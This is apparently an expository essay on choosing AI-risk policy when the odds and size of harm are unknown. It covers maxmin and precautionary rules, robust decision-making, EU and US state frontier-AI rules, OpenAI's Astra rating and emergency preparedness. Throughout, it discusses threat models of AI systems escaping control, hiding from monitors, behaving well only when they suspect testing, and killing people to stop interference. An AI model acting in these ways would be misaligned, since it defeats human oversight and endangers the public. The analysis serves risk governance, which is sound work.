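Someone who can't name one probability may still be able to rule some out. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for such people in 1989, called maxmin expected utility. For each option, a person calculates the expected payoff under every probability in the set and keeps the lowest result. They then choose the option whose lowest result is highest:

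choose the option *a* that maximises min over *p* in *P* of Eₚ[payoff of *a*]

If the chance of escape in the two-state table is at least 1 per cent, the choice depends on the highest chance the developer considers possible.

| Highest chance of escape | Proceed | Safeguards | Halt | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 480 | 440 | 0 | Proceed |
| 60% | 220 | 260 | 0 | Safeguards |
| 90% | −170 | −10 | 0 | Halt |

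If the set contains a single probability, the rule is the same as maximising expected value. If the set contains every probability from 0 to 100 per cent, the rule is maximin. The rule also accounts for the choices people make with Ellsberg's urn, because both times they pick the bet whose lowest possible chance of winning is higher.

The rule's result depends on only one end of the range. In this table, raising the upper limit from 40 to 60 per cent changes the decision, but lowering the lower limit from 1 to 0.001 per cent does not. An analyst usually has little evidence for either limit.

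Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, prefers a variant called α-maxmin, which weighs the best expected payoff as well as the worst. If the probability range is 1 to 90 per cent and the developer gives the worst expected payoff a weight α of 0.7, proceeding scores 177, safeguards 230 and halting 0. The developer therefore uses safeguards, although it would halt if it considered only the worst expected payoff.

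Farber likes the method because officials have to answer only three questions: what is the best outcome plausible enough to consider, what is the worst, and how optimistic or pessimistic should they be in balancing the two? The arithmetic is simple, and the value judgement is made by the officials responsible for it instead of being hidden in a technical model. But a pessimist and an optimist can reach opposite decisions from the same figures, which matters a great deal for AI because its best and worst cases are both extreme.

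### Versions of the precautionary principle

Laws and treaties seldom mention these formal rules and more often invoke the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction but gives no guidance on which measures to take. Stronger versions require action whenever serious harm is possible, which invites the objection that acting and not acting may both lead to catastrophe.

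In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner responds to the complaint that the precautionary principle has no commonly accepted definition and no criteria for applying it. He proposes using maximin, but only when three conditions adapted from John Rawls hold: decision-makers have no reliable information about probabilities, they care relatively little about gains beyond what maximin guarantees, and the options they reject have outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the outcomes considered must be realistic.

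The condition about gains is the hardest to meet for AI. In the two-state table, halting guarantees 0 but gives up as much as 1,000. If the 1,000 is extra consumption for people who are already well off, then in Jones's models it adds little to their lives when risk aversion is above 1, and the condition may hold. If it includes much longer lives, people have good reason to care about it. If the table also includes a rival, halting no longer guarantees 0.

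Daniel Steel, another philosopher, built his version of the precautionary principle from three parts. The first is a general requirement that scientific uncertainty not paralyse decisions. The second is a template for rules of the form "if there is evidence of strength X that an activity could cause harm Y, take precaution Z". The third, proportionality, requires precautions to be consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the principle that recommends it does not also count against it, and efficient if no less burdensome precaution would do.

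Suppose that, under the template, the developer in the invented table must avoid any option that could plausibly lose more than 200. With two states, this rules out proceeding, and safeguards are more efficient than halting because halting loses far more. With a rival, halting could lose 400, so the same limit rules out both proceeding and halting and leaves only safeguards. If the limit were 50, every option would be unacceptable once there was a rival. Under Steel's consistency requirement, the developer would then have to revise the limit or demand stronger evidence of harm, rather than conclude that nothing is allowed. His version can therefore handle cases where proceeding and halting are both dangerous, though someone still has to set the limit.

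Some doubt that there is a single precautionary principle. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects Gardiner's claim that his version matches our intuitions about the central cases. It argues that a handful of separate precautionary practices, modelled on navigation, fit them better, and that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong.

Philosophers also disagree about why precaution makes sense. Many defend it as a response to unknown odds, but *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that aversion to risk itself is a better foundation. If researchers established that the chance of escape was exactly 30 per cent, someone who was cautious only because the odds were unknown would maximise expected value and proceed without safeguards, for an expected payoff of 610 rather than 530. Someone averse to risk could still prefer safeguards, because risk aversion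 means giving extra weight to worse outcomes even when the odds are known.

### Sunstein's exceptions and the advice to regulators

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is a leading critic of the precautionary principle, largely because regulation creates risks of its own. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls that rule in general "a terrible idea" for regulation, since it is likely to reduce well-being. He allows four exceptions:

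- the worst cases are very bad and not improbable;
- they are improbable but so bad that removing them is worth the expected cost;
- the probability distribution has a fat tail;
- nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

Maximin and ordinary cost-benefit analysis lead to the same decision when the worst cases are likely enough or bad enough to justify removing them. Maximin changes the decision only where a fat tail or missing probabilities make cost-benefit analysis unreliable. AI plausibly has both problems. But Sunstein also urges caution about regulating a technology that might bring "miracles", and AI may be the clearest example of one.

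Sunstein has since taken missing probabilities more seriously. In *Averting Catastrophe*, he argues that maximin may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case is too disastrous to contemplate. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), he insists that such uncertainty is real and may apply to AI, and describes his concluding paragraphs as "a (mildly desperate) request for help". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal study, applies his Anti-Catastrophe Principle to AI and concludes more confidently that governments would be justified in regulating without conclusive evidence of existential risk. Even if that is right, regulators would still have to decide whether to require safeguards or a halt.

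Sunstein's earlier work offers a way to distinguish them. As Farber explains, under the mildest version of his principle, regulators need only consider unlikely catastrophes. Under a stricter version, they buy a margin of safety, as people buy insurance, and its size depends on its price. Under the strictest, they try to eliminate the worst case. In the two-state table, safeguards are a margin of safety that costs 200 if the system is benign, and halting eliminates the worst case at a cost of 1,000.

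Phillips-Robins thinks regulators should reject decision rules that do without probabilities and estimate the probabilities instead. He calls deep uncertainty incoherent in practical policymaking, because an official who must choose is implicitly relying on some view of the probabilities. In his example, a new heart drug will probably save thousands of lives, but there is a 0.001 per cent chance that trials missed a serious long-term problem affecting millions. A regulator who followed maximin would have to reject the drug. Phillips-Robins wants agencies to start with a quantified cost-benefit analysis and add a convincing qualitative argument wherever the result depends on tiny chances of enormous losses.

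The drug example is a good argument against using maximin everywhere, but it works only because experts can estimate the 0.001 per cent probability from trials and many earlier drugs. Defenders of maximin, including Gardiner, would not apply it to that case.

Farber addresses regulators who have no such evidence. In its 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis, the US government tells agencies to present several scenarios when they can't estimate probabilities, but not how to build or use them. The Biden administration replaced this guidance in 2023 and the Trump administration restored it in 2025. Farber wants agencies to develop standard scenarios, analyse them with α-maxmin or a method called robust decision-making, and explain their choice. Agencies could also set a safe minimum standard that rules out options known to be dangerous. He does not expect any one method to suit every problem,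 and regards the formal rules as tools for clarifying a decision.

### Robust decision-making, step by step

The rules so far take the list of options as given. Robust decision-making, which RAND researchers developed, also helps analysts improve the options. They list some policies, generate many possible futures, find the conditions in which each policy fails, revise the policies to deal with those failures, and repeat the process.

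A real analysis may use a computer model to simulate from a few hundred to hundreds of thousands of futures, but a small version of the AI example needs only 18. Suppose the system escapes if someone builds it, and the developer is unsure about three things. The damage without safeguards could be 300, 900 or 3,000. Safeguards could prevent two-thirds, one-third or none of it. After a halt, a rival might or might not build a system that does a third more damage than the developer's own. These possibilities give 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 futures. The developer counts any loss above 400 as a failure.

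| Policy | Failures | Conditions for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 12 | Damage of 900 or more |
| Proceed with safeguards | 10 | Damage of 3,000, or of 900 with safeguards that prevent a third or less |
| Halt | 6 | A rival, and damage of 900 or more |
| Test the safeguards and halt unless they prevent two-thirds | 6 | Good safeguards but damage of 3,000, or poor safeguards, a rival and damage of 900 or more |
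| The same, with an agreement that stops the rival | 2 | Good safeguards but damage of 3,000 |

The last two rows are revisions. Safeguards fail ten times, which suggests testing them before relying on them. The resulting plan fails as often as halting, but it can still earn 800 if the system is benign and the safeguards pass. Four of its six failures involve a rival, which is a reason to seek an agreement before any halt.

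*Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) defines scenario discovery as identifying the combinations of inputs for which a proposed policy does worse than the alternatives. When there are thousands of futures to examine, analysts use algorithms to search for simple descriptions of these failures, such as "a rival, and damage of 900 or more".

The two remaining failures are the hardest to remove. The developer can test its safeguards but not how much damage an escape would do. If it halted whenever the damage might reach 3,000, it would always halt, because it can never rule out that figure.

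### Signposts and the value of waiting

An adaptive plan is a policy with revisions prepared in advance. Its designers commit to a first step and choose signposts, which are observations that will trigger a change of course. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends that governments revisit their preparations whenever conditions reach signposts agreed beforehand. It also gives two criteria for choosing among preparations under deep uncertainty: whether they are valuable across many possible futures, and whether they protect cheaply against the most severe ones.

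A useful signpost must appear early enough for people to act, without setting off many false alarms. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, warns that this is difficult where everyone has an incentive to keep information secret. A signpost may then become visible only when people have to react and it is too late to prepare. IST's warning levels could serve as signposts, but only for conduct that agents do not hide.

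Waiting for a signpost is most valuable when a mistake is irreversible. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping an option open can be worth paying for even if the decision-maker is indifferent to risk, because better information may arrive. Suppose the developer can wait a year, at a cost of 50, and will then know whether the system is benign. It will proceed if the system is benign and halt if it is not. If the chance of escape is *p*, waiting is worth

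1,000(1 − p) − 50

Waiting always has a higher expected value than safeguards, whose expected value is 800 − 900*p*. It also has a higher expected value than proceeding when *p* is above about 17 per cent, and than halting when *p* is below 95 per cent. So a developer who is sure only that the probability lies between 20 and 90 per cent can conclude that waiting is best.

The conclusion assumes that a year of study would settle the question, but it might not if the system can recognise tests. The conclusion also assumes that no rival uses the year to build the system.

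Barrett and colleagues observe that both choices about the superintelligence treaty look reversible, since a nation can sign and later withdraw, or refuse and later sign. But the argument for the treaty includes the premises that the first lethal failure is final and that a misaligned system conceals its aims until people have lost control. If those premises are true, no signpost will appear in time, and a government that plans to sign later may never get the chance. Barrett and colleagues also note that Yudkowsky and Soares argue much less fully for needing the treaty now than for the danger itself.

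A government can keep its options open without halting AI development. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster and preserving its long-term options, whatever course AI development takes. The strategy aims neither to win the race to advanced AI nor to slow it. It would suit a government that doubts it can control the pace of development, but would be inadequate if continuing would probably lead to a system that no one could survive.

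### Has anyone applied this to AI?

No published study appears to have applied every step of robust decision-making to AI policies and reported results. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes using the method for AI governance but reports no known examples of anyone doing so. The nearest work, *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), starts with scenarios and policy measures that members of the public had evaluated and uses language models to extend the evaluation to many more. This helps to compare measures but is a different method from robust decision-making.

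*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) considers many possible structures for models of the climate and the economy, without assuming that experts agree on how likely each is to be correct. It uses expected values for uncertain quantities within each structure, then looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all the structures. Accounting for uncertainty about model structure favours faster cuts in emissions.

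Climate researchers could test plans against thousands of simulated futures because they already had models linking emissions to losses. Researchers have no such models for AI, so most of the relationships in their simulations would be guesses. The simulations could help a government notice a weakness in its plans, such as ignoring rivals, but a plan's success in 90 per cent of them would not be good evidence that it is safe.

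### Who chooses the futures?

Info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, is meant to avoid choosing a range of futures. An analyst starts with a best guess, sets a minimum acceptable result, and picks the option that can tolerate the largest error in the guess and still achieve that minimum. Suppose the developer's best guess is a 10 per cent chance of escape. If the developer needs an expected payoff of at least 500, it should proceed, because proceeding meets this target up to a 38 per cent chance of escape and safeguards only up to 33 per cent. If 200 is enough, safeguards are better, because they meet the target up to 67 per cent and proceeding only up to 62 per cent.

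The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that the analyst searches only near the guess, moving outward until the option first fails, so possibilities further away don't affect the result. If an analyst guesses that an escape would cost $10 billion and finds a plan that can cope with 20 times as much, the plan looks very robust. But the search has covered losses only up to $200 billion, and the category that Apollo Research calls Bounded extends to almost $550 trillion. Defenders answer that the guess is the best one available and that it is useful to know how wrong it can be. This is reasonable for a cracked beam, where an engineer can base the guess on physics, but much less reasonable for the damage from an escaped agent.

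Every other method here has a related problem, because somebody has to decide which futures to include. The table with the rival could include one more state, in which safeguards make staff overconfident, so they give the system wider access and an escape causes a loss of 500. In that state, proceeding without safeguards loses 300 as before, and halting loses nothing. The worst outcomes would then be −300 for proceeding, −500 for safeguards and −400 for halting, so under maximin the developer would proceed. Maximin has now led to all three options, depending on which states were in the table.

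Phillips-Robins argues that the obvious solution, leaving out far-fetched states, brings probabilities back because it requires a threshold of plausibility. People might tolerate a 0.01 per cent chance of a reactor accident but not a 0.001 per cent chance that a new pathogen leaks from a laboratory, and they can't set such limits without numbers. Once they have the numbers, he argues, they may as well do a cost-benefit analysis. Gardiner's realistic outcomes and Farber's plausible best and worst cases both depend on a judgement about which states are too far-fetched.

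He is right that some judgement of likelihood is unavoidable, but it can be much rougher than cost-benefit analysis needs. Two officials may agree that a rival is plausible enough to pass the threshold for planning, even if one puts the chance at 5 per cent and the other at 50.

In robust decision-making, counting the futures in which an option fails can also reintroduce probabilities, because the count gives every future equal weight. If the developer distinguished two kinds of rival instead of one, halting would fail in 12 of 27 futures instead of 6 of 18. Its failure rate would rise from 33 to 44 per cent, although the developer had learned nothing about the world. Analysts can avoid this by reporting the conditions for failure instead of the count. However many futures they generate, halting fails when a rival builds the system and the damage is 900 or more, and the developer can at least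 investigate whether such a rival exists.

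## What do developers and regulators do when the size of a harm is unknown?

Even when nobody can say how much harm a model might do, developers have to decide whether to release it. The largest companies test what the model can do and tighten their precautions when it reaches a capability level they have set in advance. They began doing this voluntarily, and European and American rules have built on the practice since 2025.

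### The EU's procedure

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". Systemic risk means large-scale harm, for instance to public health, security or fundamental rights, caused by the capabilities of the most advanced models. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) sets out how a company can meet those duties, but states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The details below come from an online copy, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

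A developer that has trained an AI agent and wants to sell it in Europe starts by listing the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The developer then writes "appropriate" scenarios for each risk, deciding how many to write and how detailed to make them. If every scenario about an escaped agent ends with staff deleting the copies within a day, the developer will have only small harms to consider in the later steps.

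Next, the developer models how each risk could lead to harm, using "at least state-of-the-art" methods, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. The estimate can be a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros. It can also be a cell in a grid, such as "unlikely" and "high", or a single word, such as "moderate" or "critical". A developer that cannot tell whether an escape would cause a million euros of damage or a trillion can therefore write "critical", which avoids a made-up figure but hides how little the developer knows.

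The developer then compares the model with risk tiers it set in advance. For the four compulsory risks, the tiers must be measurable and defined by capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The definitions may also include estimates of risk, but do not have to. For loss of control, a tier might be that the agent copies itself to an outside server in half of its trials. Anyone with access to the model could check this by repeating the trials. But the developer chose the figure of one half, and it has to justify treating a model below that line as acceptable. The justification depends on how much harm such an agent could do, which the trials do not measure.

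The developer must also add a safety margin to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that understate its abilities, and safeguards that fail. The Code doesn't say how large the margin should be. An engineer who designs a beam to hold three times its expected load measures the load and the margin in the same unit, but the AI developer can only measure its margin in test results. Suppose the developer acts when the agent escapes in 30 per cent of trials instead of waiting for 50 per cent. If a released agent makes ten independent attempts and succeeds at the same rate as in the trials, its chance of escaping at least once is about 97 per cent (1 − 0.7¹⁰) with the margin and 99.9 per cent without it, so a margin that looks generous in the test results makes almost no difference to the chance of an escape.

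Finally, the developer decides whether to proceed. It may do so only if it judges each risk, and the model's overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment. It also sends the EU's AI Office the reasons for its decision and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. Listing these conditions is especially useful when the size of a harm is unknown, because an official can check whether one has arisen without knowing how bad the outcome would be.

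The Code recognises an "important role" for the precautionary principle where data are too poor for a complete assessment. Its tiers resemble Daniel Steel's template for precautionary rules, which links evidence of a possible harm to a precaution. In the tiers, the test result is the evidence and the safeguards are the precaution, but the developer does not have to specify the size of the harm.

### Does the law resolve the uncertainty?

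The legal scholar Samuel Carey argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025) that the AI Act makes uncertainty a permanent part of the law instead of reducing it. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, a threshold that about 25 models had passed by 2025. Computing power is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for harm. A model below the threshold could be dangerous if someone built it into critical infrastructure, while one above it might pose no systemic risk.

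The Act's other criterion is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This boundary moves whenever a company releases a better model, and it doesn't identify any particular harm. The European Commission can update the criteria, but only based on models that already exist. Carey concludes that the law appears to decide which risks matter but postpones that decision.

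Carey argues that the Act largely leaves that decision to the companies that create the risk. They have the expertise, but he expects them to concentrate on risks that technical tests can quantify. He also points out that the main duties fall on the company that makes the model, although harm arises when someone uses it. A product may count as low-risk under the Act even if the model inside it does not.

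The Code's drafters share some of these concerns. In a statement published with the final text, they warned that the computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, though they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. The Code also tells developers to consider, as far as they can foresee, the software and other systems in which a model will run. This brings the assessment of a model closer to an assessment of the products built on it, but developers still have to imagine how their customers will use the model.

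Carey's own example shows why a more definite law might not be better. To protect fish stocks, the EU regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape. Scientists later questioned this, because removing the large fish left a breeding stock less likely to produce large offspring. A precise rule about AI harm could go wrong in the same way. Carey does not oppose regulating these models. A procedure that companies must repeat is a reasonable response to changing evidence, but it depends on officials being able to challenge a company's answer. The drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to have 100 staff. The Act as passed in 2024 allowed the Commission to fine these companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, starting in August 2026.

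### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Three American states define a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. These figures appear in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which amends the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

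Earlier versions set a higher casualty threshold. A California State Assembly bill analysis describes a draft of SB 53 with a threshold of more than 100 people. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) gives New York's original definition of "critical harm", which the amendment replaced.

| Law | People killed or seriously injured | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, earlier draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion |
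| California SB 53, enacted September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| New York RAISE Act, original | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
| New York RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |

In all three current laws, the harm must come from a single incident. In that incident, a model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. Fifty-one serious injuries are enough, even if nobody dies. A hundred separate incidents costing $500 million each would not count, nor would a gradual loss of human authority that no single incident caused.

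These thresholds are low by the standards of research on catastrophes. In the Delphi study of AI risks, an event with 51 casualties would be only "substantial", the middle of five levels. The threshold of 10 million deaths in the paper submitted to the United Nations is 200,000 times as high. The state figures also equate $1 billion of damage with about 50 casualties, or $20 million per casualty. Halving the number of casualties was a political choice that required no new knowledge about AI.

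A threshold is one level of damage on a risk curve. Two models could each have a 1 per cent chance of crossing it, even if one could at worst injure a few hundred people and the other could kill everyone. Both would pose a catastrophic risk under the legal definition. The average loss beyond the threshold could be almost any size, depending on how fat the tail is.

The low threshold suits the laws' main purpose of making companies disclose how they manage risk. A developer with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for identifying capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". The legislature defines catastrophe by its consequences, and the company turns that definition into a test of what a model can do.

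Companies can revise their own thresholds. In California, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. From 2027, a state department will also review every year how the law defines the models and developers it covers, but not how it defines catastrophe.

Outside checks will increase, though they too focus on procedure. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), as does Illinois's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). In a version of the Illinois bill that predates the governor's signature, annual audits begin in 2028, and auditors report on the company's internal controls and whether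 it has followed its obligations. A company could pass such an audit even if it had badly misjudged how much harm its model might do.

### OpenAI's verdict on Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a leading example of the companies' approach. According to SiliconANGLE, it rates a model's cybersecurity risk as High or Critical depending on its capabilities. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and a few earlier models High. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached Critical. It based this on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments. OpenAI called the tests preliminary, according to a news report reproduced by the office of US Rep. Ted Lieu.

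OpenAI acted before it had a firmer result. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety testing, paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, and said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) cites the early evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face attack as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards at every stage of training.

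By 1 September, OpenAI had run more tests and concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this means that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them. It can do this against many well-defended targets without a human directing it at every stage. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI still planned to release Astra, with limits, and was isolating its testing environments more thoroughly.

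"Cannot rule out" means that the evidence against a Critical rating is too weak to exclude it. The rating therefore had substantial Plausibility, even if Belief in it was still low, and OpenAI took precautions on that basis. By September, OpenAI had evidence that directly supported the rating.

Further tests could have changed the August verdict in either direction. If skilled testers had tried hard to bring out Astra's abilities and it had repeatedly failed against well-protected systems, OpenAI could have ruled out Critical. The September verdict could also change, for instance if the targets turned out to be poorly protected or if defenders improved so much that Astra's methods stopped working. Outside experts with access to the model could check all of this.

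Learning how much damage could result would not change Astra's rating, because the threshold describes what the model can do. OpenAI considers consequences earlier, when it chooses which capabilities to track. The April 2025 version of its framework concerns "severe harm", meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI judged that certain hacking abilities could lead to harm on that scale. The tests show whether Astra has those abilities, but they don't test that judgement.

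The Hugging Face attack shows that a capability rating alone is a poor guide to which model will cause trouble. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a lower rating (High) than Astra, and an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named. Astra took no part. The models' conduct in that test also depended heavily on the instructions and software OpenAI gave them, although their underlying abilities stayed the same. The attack did limited damage, so it doesn't show that a model rated High could cause a catastrophe.

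### Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also describes the risk from misalignment in words. In 2026, it raised its assessment from "very low" to "low" between two system cards, the documents in which a developer describes a new model and the tests it has run on it. Readers can tell from the words alone that Anthropic judged the risk to be higher, but not whether the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

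It is also harder to say what evidence should change this assessment. A hacking test has a clear result, since the model either gets into the target or does not. Misalignment risk depends on what a model would try to do given the chance, as well as on what it could do. Proof that a model had pursued a hidden aim in real use should clearly raise the assessed risk. Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence for lowering it, because a model may behave well only when it suspects it is being tested. To return to "very low", Anthropic would need some reason to think that the model behaves the same way outside tests, or that its safeguards would contain the model if it does not.

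Two careful readers could still disagree about whether a risk is "low." One might call a one-in-1,000 chance of losing control of AI low because it probably won't happen, while the other might call it high because everyone could die. To settle the disagreement, they would have to consider probability and severity separately instead of combining them in one word.

### Capability tiers or explicit estimates?

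The main argument for relying on capability is that people can test it before any harm occurs. Independent evaluators can repeat the tests, and a company that misreports the results risks being caught. Companies and their critics can also agree that a model that can break into well-protected systems needs stronger safeguards, even if they disagree on the odds of a disaster. Laboratories already handle dangerous microbes in a similar way. They work with Ebola at the highest biosafety level without first calculating the expected number of deaths from a leak.

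AI capability thresholds rest on weaker evidence about harm than the safety level assigned to Ebola. Doctors know from past outbreaks roughly how deadly Ebola is and how it spreads, but the step from an AI capability to its consequences is largely an assumption. If that assumption is wrong, a company may place burdensome restrictions on a fairly harmless model or release a dangerous one that falls just below its threshold. A model might also do harm through an ability that nobody thought to test.

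Supporters of explicit estimates want companies to put their assumptions about risk into numbers. Suppose a government will tolerate a one-in-10,000 chance per year of an AI disaster that kills a million people. A developer's experts think that releasing a model without safeguards would create an annual chance of between one in 100,000 and one in 100. The model needs no safeguards if the lowest estimate is right, but if the highest is right, safeguards must reduce the risk a hundredfold. A critic can then challenge the range, the limit or the evidence that the safeguards are good enough. If the company promises only "stronger safeguards", nobody can tell how strong they need to be.

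Numbers would also let a regulator combine the risks from several companies. If ten developers each ran an independent 1 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 10 per cent. A regulator can't do this calculation with ten verdicts of "low". Under the EU Code, each developer is expected to judge the overall risk from its own model, but this doesn't produce a total for the industry.

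Nobody can check the estimates. An official can rerun a hacking test but has no similar way to find out whether the chance of a million deaths was one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. The company also has a commercial reason to choose the lower figure. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. With so little evidence, a company could defend a wide range of estimates as reasonable. A precise figure might reassure the public more than an admission of ignorance would.

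Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a compromise in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), in which companies would decide how much risk is tolerable, use that limit to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions about particular models. Anderljung later became one of the vice-chairs who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter, which allows this approach but doesn't require it.

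The compromise keeps unreliable estimates out of the final decision while making companies explain why they set their thresholds where they did. It works best for cyberattacks, where past losses give some idea of how much damage a given capability could do. For loss of control, a company would have to set the threshold with almost no evidence about how harm grows with capability. It could still publish the range of harms it considered and say which one it used, so that others could see how much the threshold depends on that choice.

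## How can anyone prepare for outcomes that cannot be sized?

Companies set capability thresholds to keep a dangerous model from doing harm. Governments, hospitals and banks have to plan for those precautions to fail, without knowing whether the harm would last an afternoon or be permanent. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) draws on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts also prepare for threats without knowing their exact nature and timing. Many of their preparations limit how far a disaster spreads, however large it would otherwise have become.

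### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers that protect humanity. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive a global catastrophe to rebuild. A danger causes extinction only if it gets through all three, so the probability of extinction is

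p = c × g × e

where *c* is the chance of a catastrophe, *g* the chance that a catastrophe becomes global, and *e* the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

Halving any one of these factors halves the total. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which factor they can halve most often with the money they have. The first improvements to a layer are usually the cheapest, so a large budget tends to do the most good when it is split between layers. Suppose a government has three equal grants to give, and each of the three layers fails 40 per cent of the time, for an overall risk of 6.4 per cent. The first grant to a layer halves its failure rate, a second cuts what remains by a quarter, and a third by a tenth. Spending all three grants on prevention lowers the overall risk to about 2.2 per cent, while spending one on each layer lowers it to 0.8 per cent.

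Some layers of defense are not worth the money. Once a large asteroid has hit, nobody can stop the damage from becoming global, so planners should spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food instead.

The example also assumes that the layers fail independently of one another, which may not be true for AI. If each of the three layers fails independently one time in five, the overall risk is 0.8 per cent, and halving all three failure rates cuts it to 0.1 per cent. Now add a 5 per cent chance of an AI system that defeats every layer by hiding from monitors, outpacing responders and foiling the survivors' plans. The overall risk rises to about 5.8 per cent, and halving the ordinary failure rates lowers it only to 5.1 per cent. A planner who estimates *g* and *e* from ordinary incidents will therefore get values that are far too low.

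Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave interactions between layers of defence out of their calculation, though they discuss how one event can weaken several layers. The deadliest accident in aviation history was a collision between two planes on a runway at Tenerife in 1977. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights there, and the congestion stopped controllers from keeping taxiing planes off the runway.

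"Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction" classifies an AI system that kills people to stop them interfering as an "agency risk", in which something deliberately tries to reach everyone. Such a system might find out where the shelters are, which an asteroid or a virus cannot do. Resilience is therefore probably the weakest layer of defence against the most severe AI scenarios, so more depends on prevention and response.

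### When does an incident become an emergency?

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), describes serious gaps in emergency response for AI, starting with detection. Experts do not agree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs are best. Governments depend on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and outsiders can modify open models without anyone watching.

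Containment is also uncertain. Firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough, and other measures may fail if a system controls many resources before anyone notices. Powerful systems run across many computers, so there is no single off switch (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). Companies are instead trying layers of defence that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and cut off the resources they need.

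Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. For harms of unknown size, this is the most important gap, because without a threshold, officials who receive an alarm have to argue, while the agent is still running, about how bad things might get.

A government can set a trigger for responding to an AI escape without knowing whether an unchecked escape would cost $1 trillion or end in extinction. Suppose a full response costs $50 million and only one alarm in 200 is real. Responding to every alarm then costs $10 billion for each real emergency, so officials only have to judge whether acting early would save more than that on average. The trigger can be something observable, such as copies of an agent running on computers that its developer cannot reach.

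*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes also using developers' capability thresholds as triggers and repeating the capability tests at set intervals. This gives early warning that a model could do great harm, but it doesn't detect an escape.

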